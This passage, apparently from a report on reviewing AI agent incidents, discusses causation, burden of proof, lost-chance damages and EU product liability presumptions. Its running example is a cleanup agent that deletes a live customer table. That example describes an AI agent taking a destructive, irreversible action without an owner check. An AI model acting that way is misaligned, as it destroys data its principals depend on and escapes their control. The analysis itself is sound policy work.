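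The second version is longer, but engineers can still act on it. It also tells a lawyer which part to argue about.

Sidhu and colleagues want reporters to mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. That works well for dates and numbers of users. For counterfactuals, "unknown" is too broad, because it covers both facts that nobody has looked up yet and facts that no data could supply. A follow-up report can fill in the first kind. If reviewers don't separate the two, managers may keep paying for tests that can't settle the second.

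### Deciding when the answer stays undetermined

The company can decide about prevention immediately, because it needs only the rate claim. The check is worth installing if its cost per task is less than

(p − q) × L

where p and q are the harm rates without and with the check, and L is the cost of losing a table. If a lost table costs €5,000, the check saves €500 per task on average. Should it cost €20 in staff time and delay, the decision is easy. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, where the check lowers the harm rate by only 1 point, it saves €50.

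Compensation is different because the customers are asking about their own loss. Under the usual "but for" test of causation, the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the loss would not have occurred without the defendant's fault. The probability must therefore exceed one half, and a range of 0.33 to 1 includes values both above and below that threshold.

As a rule of thumb, some courts require a doubling of the risk to prove what caused a particular plaintiff's illness. Zhang, Wang and Miao cite a federal court in California that applied this rule to breast implants (*In re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation*, 2004). Going without the check raised the risk to the customer table by a factor of only 1.5, so under this rule the customers would lose for lack of proof. The review shouldn't describe that result as evidence that the check would have failed.

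When the answer is undetermined, the side with the burden of proof loses. More data of the same kind can't raise the lower bound above one half for the customers, or bring the upper bound below one half for the operator if the law puts the burden on it. Lawmakers and judges choose which side bears this risk, and they have several options besides leaving it with the customers.

#### Paying for a lost chance

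A court can treat the chance itself as what the claimant lost. English courts do this when the outcome depended on what a third party would have done, following *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused damages to a patient whose delayed cancer diagnosis had reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. French courts compensate lost chances more widely, including in medical cases. In the deletion case, the third party would be the table's owner, although an owner who works for the defendant might not count as one.

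The attraction of this rule is that the chance before the run is identifiable. Without the check, the table's chance of survival was 70% instead of 80%, whatever the noise model. The difficulty is the amount. Suppose 100 such tasks lead to 30 losses of equal value, and everyone who loses a table claims:

| Payment to each claimant | Total paid for 30 losses |
|---|---|
| 10% of the loss (the fall in the chance of survival) | 3 full losses |
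| One third of the loss (the fall divided by the harm rate) | 10 full losses |
| The whole loss | 30 full losses |

The missing check adds a net 10 losses per hundred tasks, so the operator pays for the added damage only under the middle row. One third is also the lower bound on the probability that the check would have saved a given table. A court that wants operators to face the right costs overall should prefer the middle row, though some claimants will then receive money for losses the check would not have prevented and others too little.

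#### Presuming the cause

A court can also presume causation and let the defendant disprove it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, takes this approach for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 contains presumptions that help:

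- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely.
- The court presumes the defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose.

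The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions. Suppose a court finds that the cleanup agent was defective because it was sold without any safeguard for live tables. Losing a live table is the typical result of that defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused the loss. The manufacturer would then have to show that the table would have been lost even with a safeguard. It couldn't show that from harm rates of 30% and 20%, so it would lose because of the same uncertainty that makes the customers lose under the ordinary rule.

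Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and they can't claim for data used for professional purposes. In the deletion case, the company therefore couldn't claim for its customer table, but someone who had stored family photographs with the company could claim if the agent had deleted them. The claim would be against the agent's manufacturer, and a company that only uses the agent usually isn't its manufacturer.

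### Can operators hide behind the uncertainty?

Customers who lost their data may find it suspiciously convenient for the operator that the review concludes nobody can tell whether the owner check would have helped. The operator chose the agent, decided what to log and skipped the check. Worse, an operator that expects such a conclusion has a reason to log less, because poor records widen the range of possible answers.

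When logs are missing, reviewers should resolve the uncertainty against whoever should have kept them. In the earlier example, the check would have saved the table with a probability of at least 0.87 if the ownership record was up to date, but anywhere from 0 to 1 if it was not. If the operator overwrote the record after the incident, the reviewers can assume that it was up to date. The customers then meet the "more likely than not" standard, and the operator gains nothing by losing the evidence.

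This rule should apply only to records that the law, a contract, the operator's own policy or ordinary care required. Otherwise a review would treat a company that deletes logs on schedule to protect its users the same as one that destroys evidence. The rule also can't apply to information that no log could have held, such as the owner's reply to a question the agent never asked.

An undetermined cause also doesn't excuse a breach of duty. If the agent ran without an owner check that the operator's policy required, reviewers should report the breach as a separate finding with its own grade, here "settled". An employer can discipline people for the breach, a customer can end the contract, and a regulator can order a change. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can order an operator to retain data and can fine it for ignoring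 the order without having to prove that the missing data caused any harm.

The objection still has some force for compensation. A customer who proves a breach but not its effect may receive nothing under the ordinary rule, even if the check would have saved the data. A more confident review would not solve this, because its confidence would come from a noise model that somebody chose after the event. The law can solve it by making an operator liable for whatever its agent wrongly deletes, with or without fault. The court then only has to decide whether the table would have survived if the agent had left it alone, rather than whether the check would have saved it, and the log is usually enough to determine that.
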